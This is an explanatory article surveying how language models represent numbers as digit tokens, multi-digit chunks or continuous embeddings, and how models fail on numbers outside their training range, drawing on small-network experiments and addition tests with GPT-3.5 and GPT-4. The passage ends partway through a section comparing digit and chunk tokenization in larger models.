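# How language models represent numbers, as tokens or as continuous values, and what happens outside the training range

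## How a number enters and leaves a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. The string 48213 is a row of five characters, but it also represents a quantity, slightly larger than 48212 and about a hundred times larger than 482. Most language models receive only the characters, which a fixed rule splits into pieces. Some research models receive the quantity as a list of coordinates computed from its size. The choice affects what a model can learn about numbers and how it goes wrong on numbers that weren't in its training data, especially those larger or longer than any that were.

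### From text to vectors and back

The pieces are tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary that the model reads and writes one at a time. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. Most tokenizers work in two steps, described in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026). A splitting rule first divides the text into short stretches. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding then joins characters into longer tokens inside each stretch, following a ranked list of merges. No merge can cross from one stretch to the next, so if the rule allows at most three digits per stretch, no token can contain four digits.

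The model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, give the standard definition, in which a large matrix has one column per vocabulary entry and a token's embedding is its column. The columns usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The lookup itself does not place the vector for 7 near the vector for 8. If a token never appears in the training data, training hardly changes its vector.

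A continuous embedding computes a number's vector from its magnitude instead of looking it up, so nearby numbers get nearby vectors even if they did not appear in training. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) combine the two methods in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, placing one computed vector before a number's ordinary tokens and leaving those tokens unchanged.

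The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its attention layers let each position draw information from earlier ones. Because 48213 and 31284 contain the same digits, the model also needs information about their order, which a position encoding supplies. RoPE, the common kind, rotates the vectors that attention compares. The angle of rotation grows with position, so how well two tokens match depends on the distance between them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open 400-billion-parameter model that uses RoPE in three layers out of four and no position encoding in the fourth. The fourth layer still has some information about order, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

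Between these steps sit normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size. The usual one is RMSNorm, and Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, writes out its formula, which in plain notation is

RMSNorm(z) = w · z / √(mean of z² + ε)

where w is a learned weight for each coordinate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40). Before the weights come in, both turn into roughly (0.85, 1.13). The direction survives and the length is gone, which is harmless for words and potentially fatal for a scheme that stores a number's size in the length of its vector.

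To produce output, the model turns a vector back into text. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model can instead have a number head, an output layer that produces a numeric value directly.

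### Five ways to write 48213

| Scheme | 48213 becomes | Tokens | Vocabulary entries for whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens | 4, 8, 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Chunk tokens, grouped from the left | 482, 13 | 2 | up to 1,110 |
| Chunk tokens, grouped from the right | 48, 213 | 2 | up to 1,110 |
| Whole-number token | 48213 | 1 | 100,000 (for 0 to 99,999) |
| Vector scaled by value | 48213 × one learned vector | 1 | 1 placeholder |

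The figure of 1,110 counts ten one-digit strings, a hundred two-digit strings and a thousand three-digit strings. Strings with leading zeros are included because 10005, grouped from the left, is 100 followed by 05. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 199,998 vocabulary entries for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3, so a full set of chunks takes up about half a percent of gpt-oss's vocabulary. A token for every whole number up to 99,999 would fill half of it. Going up to six digits would take a million entries, nearly four times Gemma 3's vocabulary, and the model would have to learn the meaning of each entry from that entry's own appearances in the text. Dutulescu and colleagues ask how often 153 has to occur before a model can tell it from 154.

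The direction of grouping affects whether a token's position in the number fixes its place value. When digits are grouped in threes from the left, 48213 becomes 482, 13, and the token 482 represents hundreds. Append a zero and the number becomes 482, 130, where the same token represents thousands. When digits are grouped from the right, the last group always holds units, tens and hundreds, and the group before it always holds thousands. Grouping from the right is harder to implement, because a rule that reads from the left must look ahead to the end of the digits before making the first cut. Sirovatka and colleagues chose it because of evidence that it helps arithmetic, and first wrote it as a single search pattern. That pattern took minutes per document when the text contained very long strings of digits, so they replaced it with three simpler steps and a cap of 510 digits.

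The last row of the table is the simplest continuous embedding. In xVal, the best-known example, a placeholder replaces each number in the text, and the model multiplies the placeholder's embedding by the number. The vocabulary therefore doesn't limit which numbers the model can take as input, but the model needs a number head to output them, because the placeholder is the same for every number.

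### Which models use which scheme

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no special treatment for digits. According to Buckley (2024), in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, byte-pair encoding gave small numbers, the years from 1930 to 2020 and common values such as 10000 their own tokens, and split other numbers more or less arbitrarily. OpenAI's splitting rule at the time kept a run of digits together, whatever its length. Its successor, cl100k, limits each run to three digits, as the patterns printed in *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (2026) show.

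Other developers gave each digit its own token. When *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared the two approaches, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA used single-digit tokens, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a separate token for each number of one, two or three digits. Meta then switched from single digits in Llama 2 to groups of three in Llama 3, according to a short history by Hugging Face. DeepSeek also switched. The same history reports single-digit tokens in DeepSeek-V2, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds a token for every number from 0 to 999 in DeepSeek-V3.

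In 2026, some models still split numbers into single digits and others into multi-digit chunks. Sah's comparison of recent releases finds strictly one digit per token in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and chunks of one to three digits in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, list the earlier Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 as digit-by-digit models too, along with Mistral. Dutulescu and colleagues classify gpt-oss as a model that uses chunks. Chaudhary finds that Llama 4 has adopted the splitting pattern of OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, which takes digits in runs of one to three according to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports mainly three-digit groups in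 Olmo 3. The splitting rules of Moonshot's Kimi K2, K2.5 and K2.6, as reproduced in docs.rs' *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, also limit chunks to three digits, as do those of *Motif 3* (2026).

A splitting rule, however, only limits how many digits a token can hold. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for testing tokenizers, includes some tokenizers whose rule permits groups of three digits but whose vocabulary has no number token longer than one digit. For Kimi and Motif, the rule makes multi-digit tokens very likely but does not prove that they exist.

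Nearly all the chunking models group from the left. The rule that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o turns 1234567 into 123, 456, 7, as *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) illustrates. Trinity Large, with 1, 234, 567, is the exception among these. Closed models are harder to check, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found a way to get at two of Anthropic's Claude models. It lengthened a number one digit at a time up to forty digits and asked Anthropic's token-counting service for the total at each step. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth, which fits groups of three from the left. (Anthropic describes the counts as estimates, and a count does not show where the boundaries lie.)

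None of these general-purpose models takes a number's magnitude as input. Only experimental and special-purpose models use single tokens for whole numbers above 999 or continuous embeddings.

### What counts as a wrong answer

Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a single number that measures how bad its predictions are. For models that output tokens, the loss is nearly always cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over the text.

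Suppose the correct answer is 500, and 500 is a single token. One model assigns a probability of 0.1 to 500 and 0.9 to 499, while another assigns 0.1 to 500 and 0.9 to 900. Both have a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.3, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Mean squared error, the usual loss for a number head, squares the difference between the prediction and the correct value, so predicting 499 gives a loss of 1 and predicting 900 gives a loss of 160,000.

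Splitting numbers into digit tokens does not make the loss reflect numerical distance. If the correct number is 500, predicting 4 as the first digit is penalized as much as predicting 9. During training, the model then receives the correct 5 before predicting the second digit, whatever it predicted for the first, so the loss never compares two whole numbers. Counting matching digits would be worse, since 900 matches 500 in two places while 499, which is much closer, matches in none.

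Baeumel and colleagues point out that the loss applies to one output token at a time, so the tokenizer determines how much of an answer the model must predict in one step. If the answer to a sum is 578, random guessing among valid tokens succeeds one time in a thousand when 578 is one token, and one time in ten at each step when each digit is a token. The chance of guessing the whole answer is the same, (1/10)³, but separate digits give the model a loss for each place instead of a single loss for the whole number.

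Cross-entropy does not reward a model for giving probability to numbers near the correct one, but the model can still learn that 499 and 500 are neighbours. If the two occur in similar sentences, the best prediction for such a sentence gives some probability to both, and their embeddings can become similar as a result.

Squared error penalizes a prediction that is off by 213 equally whether the true value is 48213, where the error is under half a percent, or 213, where it is 100 percent. In data that mix small and large numbers, the large ones therefore dominate the training. A head that produces one value also can't represent two separate likely answers. If 100 and 900 are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 500, which may be impossible.

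Spithourakis and Riedel tried a number head that produces a probability curve over the whole number line by blending 256 bell curves, with weights that depend on the preceding text. On hospital records, its mean percentage error was 18% lower than that of the next-best method, but that method simply answered with the median every time. On scientific papers, its mean percentage error was 54% lower than the next-best method's, although its median error was 90%, against 52% for a model that wrote numbers digit by digit.

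### Three kinds of new number

A small model could learn from scratch to double numbers, training on every whole number from 0 to 199 except 113, so the largest answer in its training data is 398. Three tests are possible, and papers often call them all generalisation without distinguishing them.

Interpolation is prediction for unseen values that lie between values seen in training, here 113. With digit tokens, the model has already seen a 1 in the hundreds place, a 1 in the tens and a 3 in the units, but never all together. With whole-number tokens, 113 has an untrained embedding, and what the model learned about 112 and 114 does not carry over to it. Chunk tokens have the same problem, because 113 fits into one chunk. The problem is milder in a large pretrained model, since 113 will have occurred somewhere in its training text. Producing the answer is also difficult if 226 is a single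 token that was never the correct answer in training, because every training step has lowered its probability. For a vector scaled by value, this is about the easiest case, because 113 has the same direction as the training values and a magnitude between theirs.

Value extrapolation is prediction for values larger or smaller than any in training, such as 450 when the training numbers stop at 199. A model with digit tokens has been trained on the 4 in 4, 40 and 104, but never on a 4 in the hundreds place, in either questions or answers. Chunks grouped from the right can have the same problem with longer numbers. If the training numbers ran to 199,999, the chunk 450 would have appeared at the end of numbers such as 12,450, but never in the thousands group, where it appears in 450,000. When the training numbers stop at 199, a single chunk or whole-number token for 450 has an untrained embedding,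 if it has one at all. Spithourakis and Riedel note that models with a fixed vocabulary of numerals map every unseen numeral to the same "unknown" token, which makes 450 and 9,000 identical. A scaled vector for 450 has the same direction as in training but a new magnitude. Training has not fixed what later layers do at that magnitude, and a normalisation layer may shrink the vector until it is hard to tell from the one for 199.

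Length extrapolation is prediction for numbers with more digits than any in training, such as 48213 for the doubling model. Among ordinary positive integers, a longer number is always larger, so every test of length also tests value. Only a case like 450, which is larger than the training numbers but no longer, tests value separately. With digit tokens, the fourth and fifth digits of 48213 are at positions the model never used in training. The first digit's meaning also changes, because its place value depends on how many digits follow, and the model has not yet read those when it processes the 4.

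With chunk tokens, the point at which a longer number needs another token varies. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama 3. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 uses one token for every number up to 999 and several for longer ones. A chunk-token model trained only on numbers up to 999 would therefore have had no training on numbers split into two tokens. The scaled vector has no digits to count, so 48213 is just another value outside the range, much further out than 450.

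## Small tests on numbers outside the training range

A model that learned to double numbers up to 199 can fail on 450 because its vector for 450 is untrained, because its layers mishandle a good vector, or because training has taught it not to output answers as large as 900. These causes are hard to tell apart in a large language model, so researchers have separated them using small networks whose training numbers they control.

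### Copying a number

The simplest test uses raw values instead of tokens. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), Trask, Hill and colleagues trained small networks to take a number as input and output the same number. The training values ran from −5 to 5 and the test values from −1000 to 1000. The researchers trained 100 networks with each of 14 activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers that let a network compute more than straight lines.

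Networks with the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, were wrong by 494 on average. A network that answered 5 to everything above 5, and −5 to everything below −5, would be wrong by about 495, so the tanh networks' outputs had in effect stopped growing at the edge of the training range. They could not grow much further because each output is a weighted sum of eight values between −1 and 1. Networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, did better, with an average error of 84. A ReLU network's output continues in a straight line after its last bend, but the slope of that line may be wrong. Networks with no activation function had almost no error, because they can only produce straight lines and the correct answer was a straight line.

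Trask and colleagues found the same behaviour in an agent that had to reach a square on a grid at a given time. It was trained on times from 5 to 12, and when given any later time, it arrived at 12. Transformers that take real-valued inputs also have such limits, called boundary values, which are the largest and smallest outputs a model produces.

### A layer built for arithmetic

Trask and colleagues proposed a new layer as the remedy. Its simpler form, the neural accumulator or NAC, multiplies the inputs x by a matrix W whose entries training pushes towards −1, 0 or 1. Each output is then a sum or difference of some of the inputs, a rule that holds at any size. The full neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, adds a second path that does the same thing to logarithms, which turns addition into multiplication and subtraction into division:

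a = Wx, where each entry of W is tanh(ŵ) · σ(m̂)

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

y = g · a + (1 − g) · m, where g = σ(Gx)

Here ŵ, m̂ and G are learned, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. With inputs 3 and 4 and both weights equal to 1, the first path gives 7 and the second gives 12. The gate g determines which one the layer outputs.

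In the original tests, the NALU added, subtracted and multiplied almost perfectly on values beyond the training range. On such values, an ordinary network's error on addition was 43% of an untrained network's. The NALU's division worked when it received all the inputs at once but failed badly when it received them one after another.

The NALU was hard to train. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, trained it from 100 random starting points on inputs between 1 and 2 and tested it on inputs between 2 and 6. They counted a run as a success only if its error was close to that of an exact solution. The NALU succeeded in 14% of runs on addition, 14% on subtraction, and none on multiplication or division. The plain NAC, which has no gate, succeeded in every run on addition and subtraction.

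The gate causes much of the problem. According to Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, it often settles on the wrong path or partway between the two. A blend of the two paths can fit the training range well and still be wrong everywhere else. The logarithm also discards the sign of its input, so the second path can't produce a negative product. Later designs fixed some of these problems by separating addition from multiplication. Mistry and colleagues call the field niche, but new designs still appear, such as the one in *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025). The layer also needs numbers as plain values, which a language model that reads tokens doesn't have.

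### Reading values out of pretrained embeddings

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked whether the same limit applied to numbers in text. They tested NAQANet, then the best model on a reading test that involves numbers. It scored 67.7 out of 100 on questions about the longest, shortest or largest item in a passage, but only 32.0 when they multiplied the numbers in each passage by a random integer between 11 and 100.

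To find the cause, Wallace and colleagues took embeddings from several models of the time, froze most of them, and trained small networks to read numbers from them. One network, which had to output a number's value, trained on a random 80% of the integers from −500 to 500. They then plotted its predictions from −2000 to 2000. It was accurate inside the training range, including on integers it had not seen. Outside that range, the result depended on the embedding. With vectors from BERT, a Google model that splits rarer words into pieces, the predictions mostly stayed near the highest training value. With word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, the predictions fell as the true numbers rose.

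Another network was given five numbers of similar size and had to pick the largest. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network was trained on numbers from 0 to 150, and the table shows its percent accuracy on larger numbers. The first column is instead for separate networks that were trained on 80% of the numbers from 0 to 99 and tested on the rest.

| Embedding | Unseen numbers within 0–99 | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
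|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16 | 17 | 22 | 15 |
| word2vec (one vector per number) | 90 | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| GloVe (one vector per number) | 90 | 19 | 17 | 21 |
| BERT (pieces of words) | 95 | 35 | 11 | 14 |
| ELMo (built from characters) | 98 | 65 | 57 | 38 |
| Character CNN, trained on the task | 97 | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Character LSTM, trained on the task | 98 | 88 | 84 | 82 |

The word2vec and GloVe rows are the most informative because both methods had already learned a vector for 155 from ordinary text, and those vectors contain information about size. When Wallace and colleagues trained a network on most of the range from 0 to 999, its typical error on unseen numbers was 19 with word2vec and 14 with GloVe, compared with 293 with random vectors. The network trained only up to 150 therefore had information about the size of 151 to 160 but still did no better than guessing. It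 had learned a way of reading the vectors that worked for the numbers it had trained on but not for the next ten.

The character-based models did much better, and the choice of test numbers probably helped them. Every number from 151 to 199 is a new combination of digits that had already appeared in the same places in the training numbers. For example, 173 has the same hundreds digit as 120 and the same tens digit as 70. Only 200 has a digit in a place where it never occurred in training. This test of value extrapolation is therefore close to interpolation for a model that reads digits, while every test number is new to a model with one vector per number.

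Wallace and colleagues also replaced the embedding with the number's value on a logarithmic scale, which worked better than the plain value. This input gave the best accuracy for picking the largest number from 0 to 99, at 99%, but its accuracy fell to 68% for numbers from 0 to 9,999, where the character CNN reached 88%. They report no results for this input outside the training range. The copying experiment suggests that it would not have solved the problem there, since those networks received exact values and still failed.

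More varied training data did help NAQANet. Wallace and colleagues added a second copy of each relevant training passage with its numbers multiplied and shifted. This doubled the model's score on questions about the largest or smallest item in passages with much bigger numbers. Adding these copies widens the training range but doesn't explain how the model behaves beyond it.

### Sums that stay within the range of the training answers

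The networks in those experiments output a plain value or picked an item from a list. Language models write numbers as tokens, and this form of output can add a limit of its own. In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) trained a transformer from scratch to add two numbers using digit tokens. It had 3.2 million parameters, which was very small even for 2022. Its 40,000 training examples added numbers between 500 and 1500. The test examples added numbers from 0 to 2500, with at least one number in each pair outside the training range.

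Over ten runs, the transformer solved 86% of new sums inside the training range and 13% of those outside. An older recurrent design solved 99.9% inside and 1.3% outside, so near-perfect accuracy inside the range was a poor guide to accuracy outside it.

Fujisawa and Kanai plotted the transformer's correct answers and found them only between 1000 and 3000, the smallest and largest answers possible in the training data (500 + 500 and 1500 + 1500). The transformer could sometimes solve 1700 + 900, even though 1700 is larger than any number it had trained on, because the answer, 2600, is within that range. It could not solve 1700 + 1700, which equals 3400. About 52% of the test problems have answers in the range, so an accuracy of 13% means the transformer solved only about a quarter of those. The problems it solved varied with the random starting point, and many of its mistakes were carrying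 errors.

Fujisawa and Kanai suggest that the limits appear because predicting a number outside the band never lowers the training loss. This is easy to see with digit tokens. Every training answer has four digits, and every one except 3000 begins with a 1 or a 2. An answer above 3000 must begin with a 3, 4 or 5, but virtually every training example made those first digits less likely. An answer below 1000 must stop after three digits, which no training answer did. The transformer therefore had boundary values too, even though it never produced a number as a single quantity and had a trained vector for every digit.

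If this explanation is right, the limits should move with the training data. Fujisawa and Kanai repeated the experiment with training numbers from 500 to 2500, which raised the largest training answer to 5000. The results were stable near the training range and became erratic when the sum exceeded 5000. Fujisawa and Kanai still counted most of the model's predictions outside the training range as wrong, so a wider range of possible answers does not guarantee correct addition within it.

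### Counting numbers that have no trained vector

In the latest version of *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) isolated the problem of tokens for whole numbers that never appeared in training. They trained small transformers to report how often a given number appears in a list of 50 numbers. The training lists used 32 different numbers, each with its own token. The test lists used 64, half of them new.

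The standard model failed on the new numbers. Yehudai and colleagues describe the embedding of such a number as "blank, untrained noise". They then tried replacing the standard embeddings with either a continuous embedding or a random vector for each number, old or new, that stayed fixed during training. Both replacements let the model count numbers it had never seen.

The success of the random vectors is more surprising than that of the continuous embedding, because random vectors carry no information about magnitude. A continuous embedding places 40 next to 41, whereas the random vector for 40 is no closer to the vector for 41 than to the one for 7. The model could still count the 40s in a list, since counting only requires it to recognise that two tokens are the same. The standard model therefore failed at this task because the vector was untrained, rather than because it lacked knowledge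 of magnitude.

An untrained embedding usually starts out as random numbers too. It probably fails where a frozen random vector works because of what happens to the other vectors. In the standard model, training changes the embeddings of the 32 familiar numbers and fits the later layers to those particular vectors. The vector for 40 misses this training and may be unlike anything those layers have learned to handle. If all the vectors are frozen, the later layers have to learn a comparison that works on random vectors in general, so it should also work on a new one.

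Training can also make unseen tokens hard to tell from each other. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, studied logic problems with unfamiliar variable names, in models that use the same matrix to read tokens and to score them as outputs. Because tokens that never occur are never the correct answer, every training step lowers their scores and pushes them all in similar directions. Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step, then shrinks the differences between them. Lazić and colleagues prove that for two unseen tokens, under plain gradient descent,

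new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance

where η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of the weight decay, r is the maximum length of the vector that the model compares with each token's vector, and p is the highest probability that the model gives to either token on any training example. Once the model fits its data well, p is close to zero, the factor drops below 1, and the two vectors converge. If the same thing happens to whole-number tokens, a model that never trained on 450 or 451 will barely be able to distinguish them.

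Lazić and colleagues found signs of this collapse in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens set aside for later use. In their own small models, freezing the embeddings or resetting them from time to time prevented it. Combining either method with more varied symbols in the training data and a shortcut for copying tokens from the input let the models reason with names they had never seen. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the importance of variety. It proves that, for a simplified transformer, training on sufficiently diverse examples is enough for certain pattern-matching tasks to carry over to unseen symbols.

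On the counting task, Yehudai and colleagues report that the absolute error of both replacements stayed flat as the set of numbers grew. But they warn that absolute error tends to shrink anyway as the set grows, because each number appears less often in a list of fixed length. The contrast with the standard model, which failed on the same task, is better evidence than the flat error. The standard model also failed on lists longer than the 50 numbers it had trained on, which is a separate problem from handling numbers with more digits.

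They conclude that one learned embedding per token is the fundamental obstacle to handling unseen tokens. That holds for counting, where a model only has to detect whether the next token is also 40, but not for addition. If the vector for 40 is random and 40 never appeared in training, nothing in the vector can lead a model to 41 as the answer to 40 + 1. The model needs either a vector that reflects the number's size or digits that it has already learned to add.

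## Adding with single-digit tokens and with three-digit tokens

Untrained vectors explain many failures on new numbers, but the choice of tokens also matters for sums inside the training range. Although the test sums are new, the model has seen every token in them thousands of times and has trained on numbers of the same size and length, so solving them is interpolation.

### One sum, two learning problems

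Baeumel and colleagues use 347 + 231 = 578 as their running example. With single-digit tokens, the question is eight tokens long (3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =), and the model chooses each of the answer's three digits from ten options, with a separate loss for each choice. Three-digit tokens shorten the question to four tokens, and the model chooses the whole answer at once from a thousand options.

They argue that these are different learning problems, although the total loss doesn't show the difference. If a model is certain that a three-digit answer begins with 5, correctly, but gives every option for the other two digits equal probability, its losses with single-digit tokens are 0, ln 10 and ln 10, a total of about 4.6. With three-digit tokens, it spreads its probability evenly over the tokens from 500 to 599, for a loss of ln 100, also about 4.6.

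The model can learn more from a mistake when each digit is a separate token. Suppose it is nearly certain that the answer is 579, but the last digit is wrong. With digit tokens, the losses on 5 and 7 are close to zero and the loss on the last digit is large, so training mainly changes how the model computes units. With a three-digit token, there is a single large loss, which is no smaller for the 5 and the 7 being correct. Digit tokens also share training across answers, because every answer in the five hundreds adjusts the score of the same token, 5, whereas the tokens from 500 to 599 have a hundred separate output vectors that start out unrelated.

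### Separating the question from the answer

An ordinary language model uses the same tokenizer for questions and answers, so comparing two such models can't show whether a difference between them comes from the question's tokens or the answer's. Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on all four combinations of single-digit and three-digit tokens for the question and the answer. Each transformer had 4 layers, vectors of 256 numbers, about 3.4 million parameters and no normalisation layers. The sums used numbers from 0 to 999 and had answers no larger than 999, so every number fitted into one three-digit token. Only the answer counted towards the loss. For each combination, the researchers trained 180 models, from ten random starting points for each of 18 settings of the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and weight decay. They tested the models on 500 sums kept out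 of training.

The main experiment used numbers written with their units first, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that answers in digits then never has to anticipate a carry, because it writes the units before the tens. The experiment was also repeated in the normal order. The table shows the share of test sums that the models got completely right, averaged over the best checkpoints (saved states of a model during training). Each combination has five checkpoints with units first and four in the normal order.

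| Question | Answer | Correct, units first | Correct, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Chunk | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Chunks | Digits | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Chunks | Chunk | 0.853 | 0.899 |

The units-first scores do not by themselves support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that the tokens of the answer drive the differences and those of the question hardly matter. If only the answer mattered, the two rows with chunk answers would have similar scores. But starting from the all-chunk model, switching only the question to digits cut the error rate from 14.7% to 1.1%, and switching only the answer cut it to 1.4%. By this measure, a model does well if the question, the answer or both use digits.

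Part of the mismatch comes from how the researchers selected checkpoints. Their main evidence for the claim is a set of training curves, which cover all ten starting points at a single setting, with a learning rate of 0.0001. At that setting, models that answered in digits learned quickly and reliably and models that answered in chunks did not, whichever tokens the question used. But the best checkpoints for the two mixed combinations all came from runs with a learning rate ten times higher. The curves therefore show typical runs at a setting that was not the best for the mixed models, while the scores show the best result each combination reached in a wide search. The scores may also be slightly too high, since the researchers seem to have picked the checkpoints by their accuracy on the same 500 sums.

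The results in the normal order fit the claim better. Both combinations with digit answers reached 1.000, and both with chunk answers scored lower. The all-chunk model gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Reversing the digits of every number only swaps one arbitrary token for another, so its task is the same in both orders, yet it scored 0.853 in one and 0.899 in the other. Differences of about 0.05 may therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.853 and 0.989 is almost three times as large. How the answer is tokenized strongly affects how reliably a small model learns to add, and how the question is tokenized matters too, at least when the answer is a chunk.

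The all-chunk model may have done worst because its training data never contains individual digits, so it has to learn from the sums alone that 347 and 957 both end in 7. Its mistakes fit this explanation. It got the hundreds digit right in 96.4% of sums, the tens in 92.2% and the units in 85.7%, and nearly every wrong answer had the wrong units digit. Knowing roughly how large the numbers are is usually enough to get the hundreds digit right, but getting the units digit right requires telling 347 from 348. *Convergent Evolution* reports a related result for six-digit sums, where embeddings acquired a periodic structure when each number was two chunks but not when most numbers were single tokens.

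### Which digits are present before the first is written

Baeumel and colleagues also tested what the models had computed by the equals sign, just before the first answer token. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each digit of the answer from the model's internal vectors. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

When the models answered in single digits, units first, the probes could read only the units digit. In the last layer, they read the tens with 11% accuracy for digit questions and 12% for chunk questions, and the hundreds with 10% and 18%. When the models answered in chunks, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, though the units were harder to read in the all-chunk model. The researchers' minimal computation hypothesis is that a model works out what the next token requires, and that training puts no direct pressure on it to do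 more.

In the normal order, the next token can require more than its own digit. The first digit of 347 + 261 = 608 is 6 only because the tens add up to 10 and carry a 1. The models that answered in digits now had some of the later digits ready in advance, but how much depended on the question:

| Question | Second digit of the answer | Third digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 29% | 13% |
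| Chunks | 69% | 56% |

Both rows are for models that answer in digits and solve every test sum, so the large difference between them must come from how the question is tokenized. This difference is hard to reconcile with the view that the question's tokens have little influence on what happens inside the model. One possible explanation is that a model given three-digit chunks combines two whole numbers and computes most of the sum at once, while a model given single digits can retrieve each pair as needed. The probes can't confirm this, because they detect only what a simple classifier can read, and a digit they miss could still be present in another form.

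### Grouping from the left and from the right

The numbers in these experiments were short enough to fit into one token. With longer numbers, where one token ends and the next begins also matters. Singh and Strouse showed this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which grouped digits in threes from the left.

OpenAI's service accepts only text, so the researchers inserted commas to change how numbers were split into tokens. The tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, but it splits 8,302,080 into 8, 302 and 080, with comma tokens in between, so the digits are grouped from the right. The researchers gave the models eight solved examples, then asked them to add two numbers of seven to nine digits each. On 90 such sums, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them. The GPT-4 version from the same month improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

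Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the model's familiarity with commas in large numbers probably doesn't explain the improvement. Separators also make the text longer, which gives the model more steps of computation. To test whether this explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse put separators between groups counted from the left, and in another test added extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither raised accuracy to the level of grouping from the right.

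In a larger set of 1,300 sums, nearly all of the difference between the two groupings came from sums where a final carry made the answer longer than both numbers. In the 900 sums without such a carry, GPT-3.5 made 56 mistakes with grouping from the left, almost as good a result as with grouping from the right. In the other 400, its accuracy with grouping from the left fell to 8.25%. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

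An example suggests why the fourth digit is the vulnerable one:

| | First chunk | Second chunk | Third chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, 8302080 | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| Second number, 3529456 | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Answer, 11831536 | 118 | 315 | 36 |

The first chunks add up to 1182, and a carry from the second chunks makes it 1183. The first chunk of the answer has room for only three of those four digits, so the 3 moves into the second chunk, next to two digits that come from a different pair of chunks. This does not happen when the answer has the same length as the longer number, because their boundaries then fall in the same places. Even in the easier group, the two original numbers often had different boundaries, since one might have seven digits and the other nine, and GPT-3.5 could handle that. It had trouble when the answer's boundaries matched neither number's.

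With grouping from the right, GPT-3.5 made only 25 mistakes in the 1,300 sums, most of them caused by carries across chunk boundaries. In 24 of the 25, the last digit of a chunk was off by one, which is what would happen if the model missed a carry from the next chunk or added one that wasn't needed.

Singh and Strouse also had GPT-3.5 insert the commas itself. When it first repeated the problem with commas and then answered with commas, it did nearly as well as when the original problem had them. When it read the problem without commas and wrote only the answer with them, most of the benefit disappeared, so regrouping the answer was not enough in this trained model. This doesn't refute the claim by Baeumel and colleagues about answer tokens, which concerns what a model learns during training, but it's another case where the tokens of the question affect the result.

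Later GPT-3.5 versions had the same weakness. The gap was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. They suggest that larger models can partly overcome the problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Number Cookbook* that grouping digits from the right also improves Llama 3. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, proposes also marking each group as thousands, millions and so on, but has not yet tested the idea.

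### Digits against chunks in larger models

Single-digit tokens avoid the boundary problem. Singh and Strouse wrote that the ideal test would train the same large model on the same data several times, changing only how it splits numbers. That is expensive and hard to make fair. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the one with three-digit tokens sees more data, because its tokens hold more digits.

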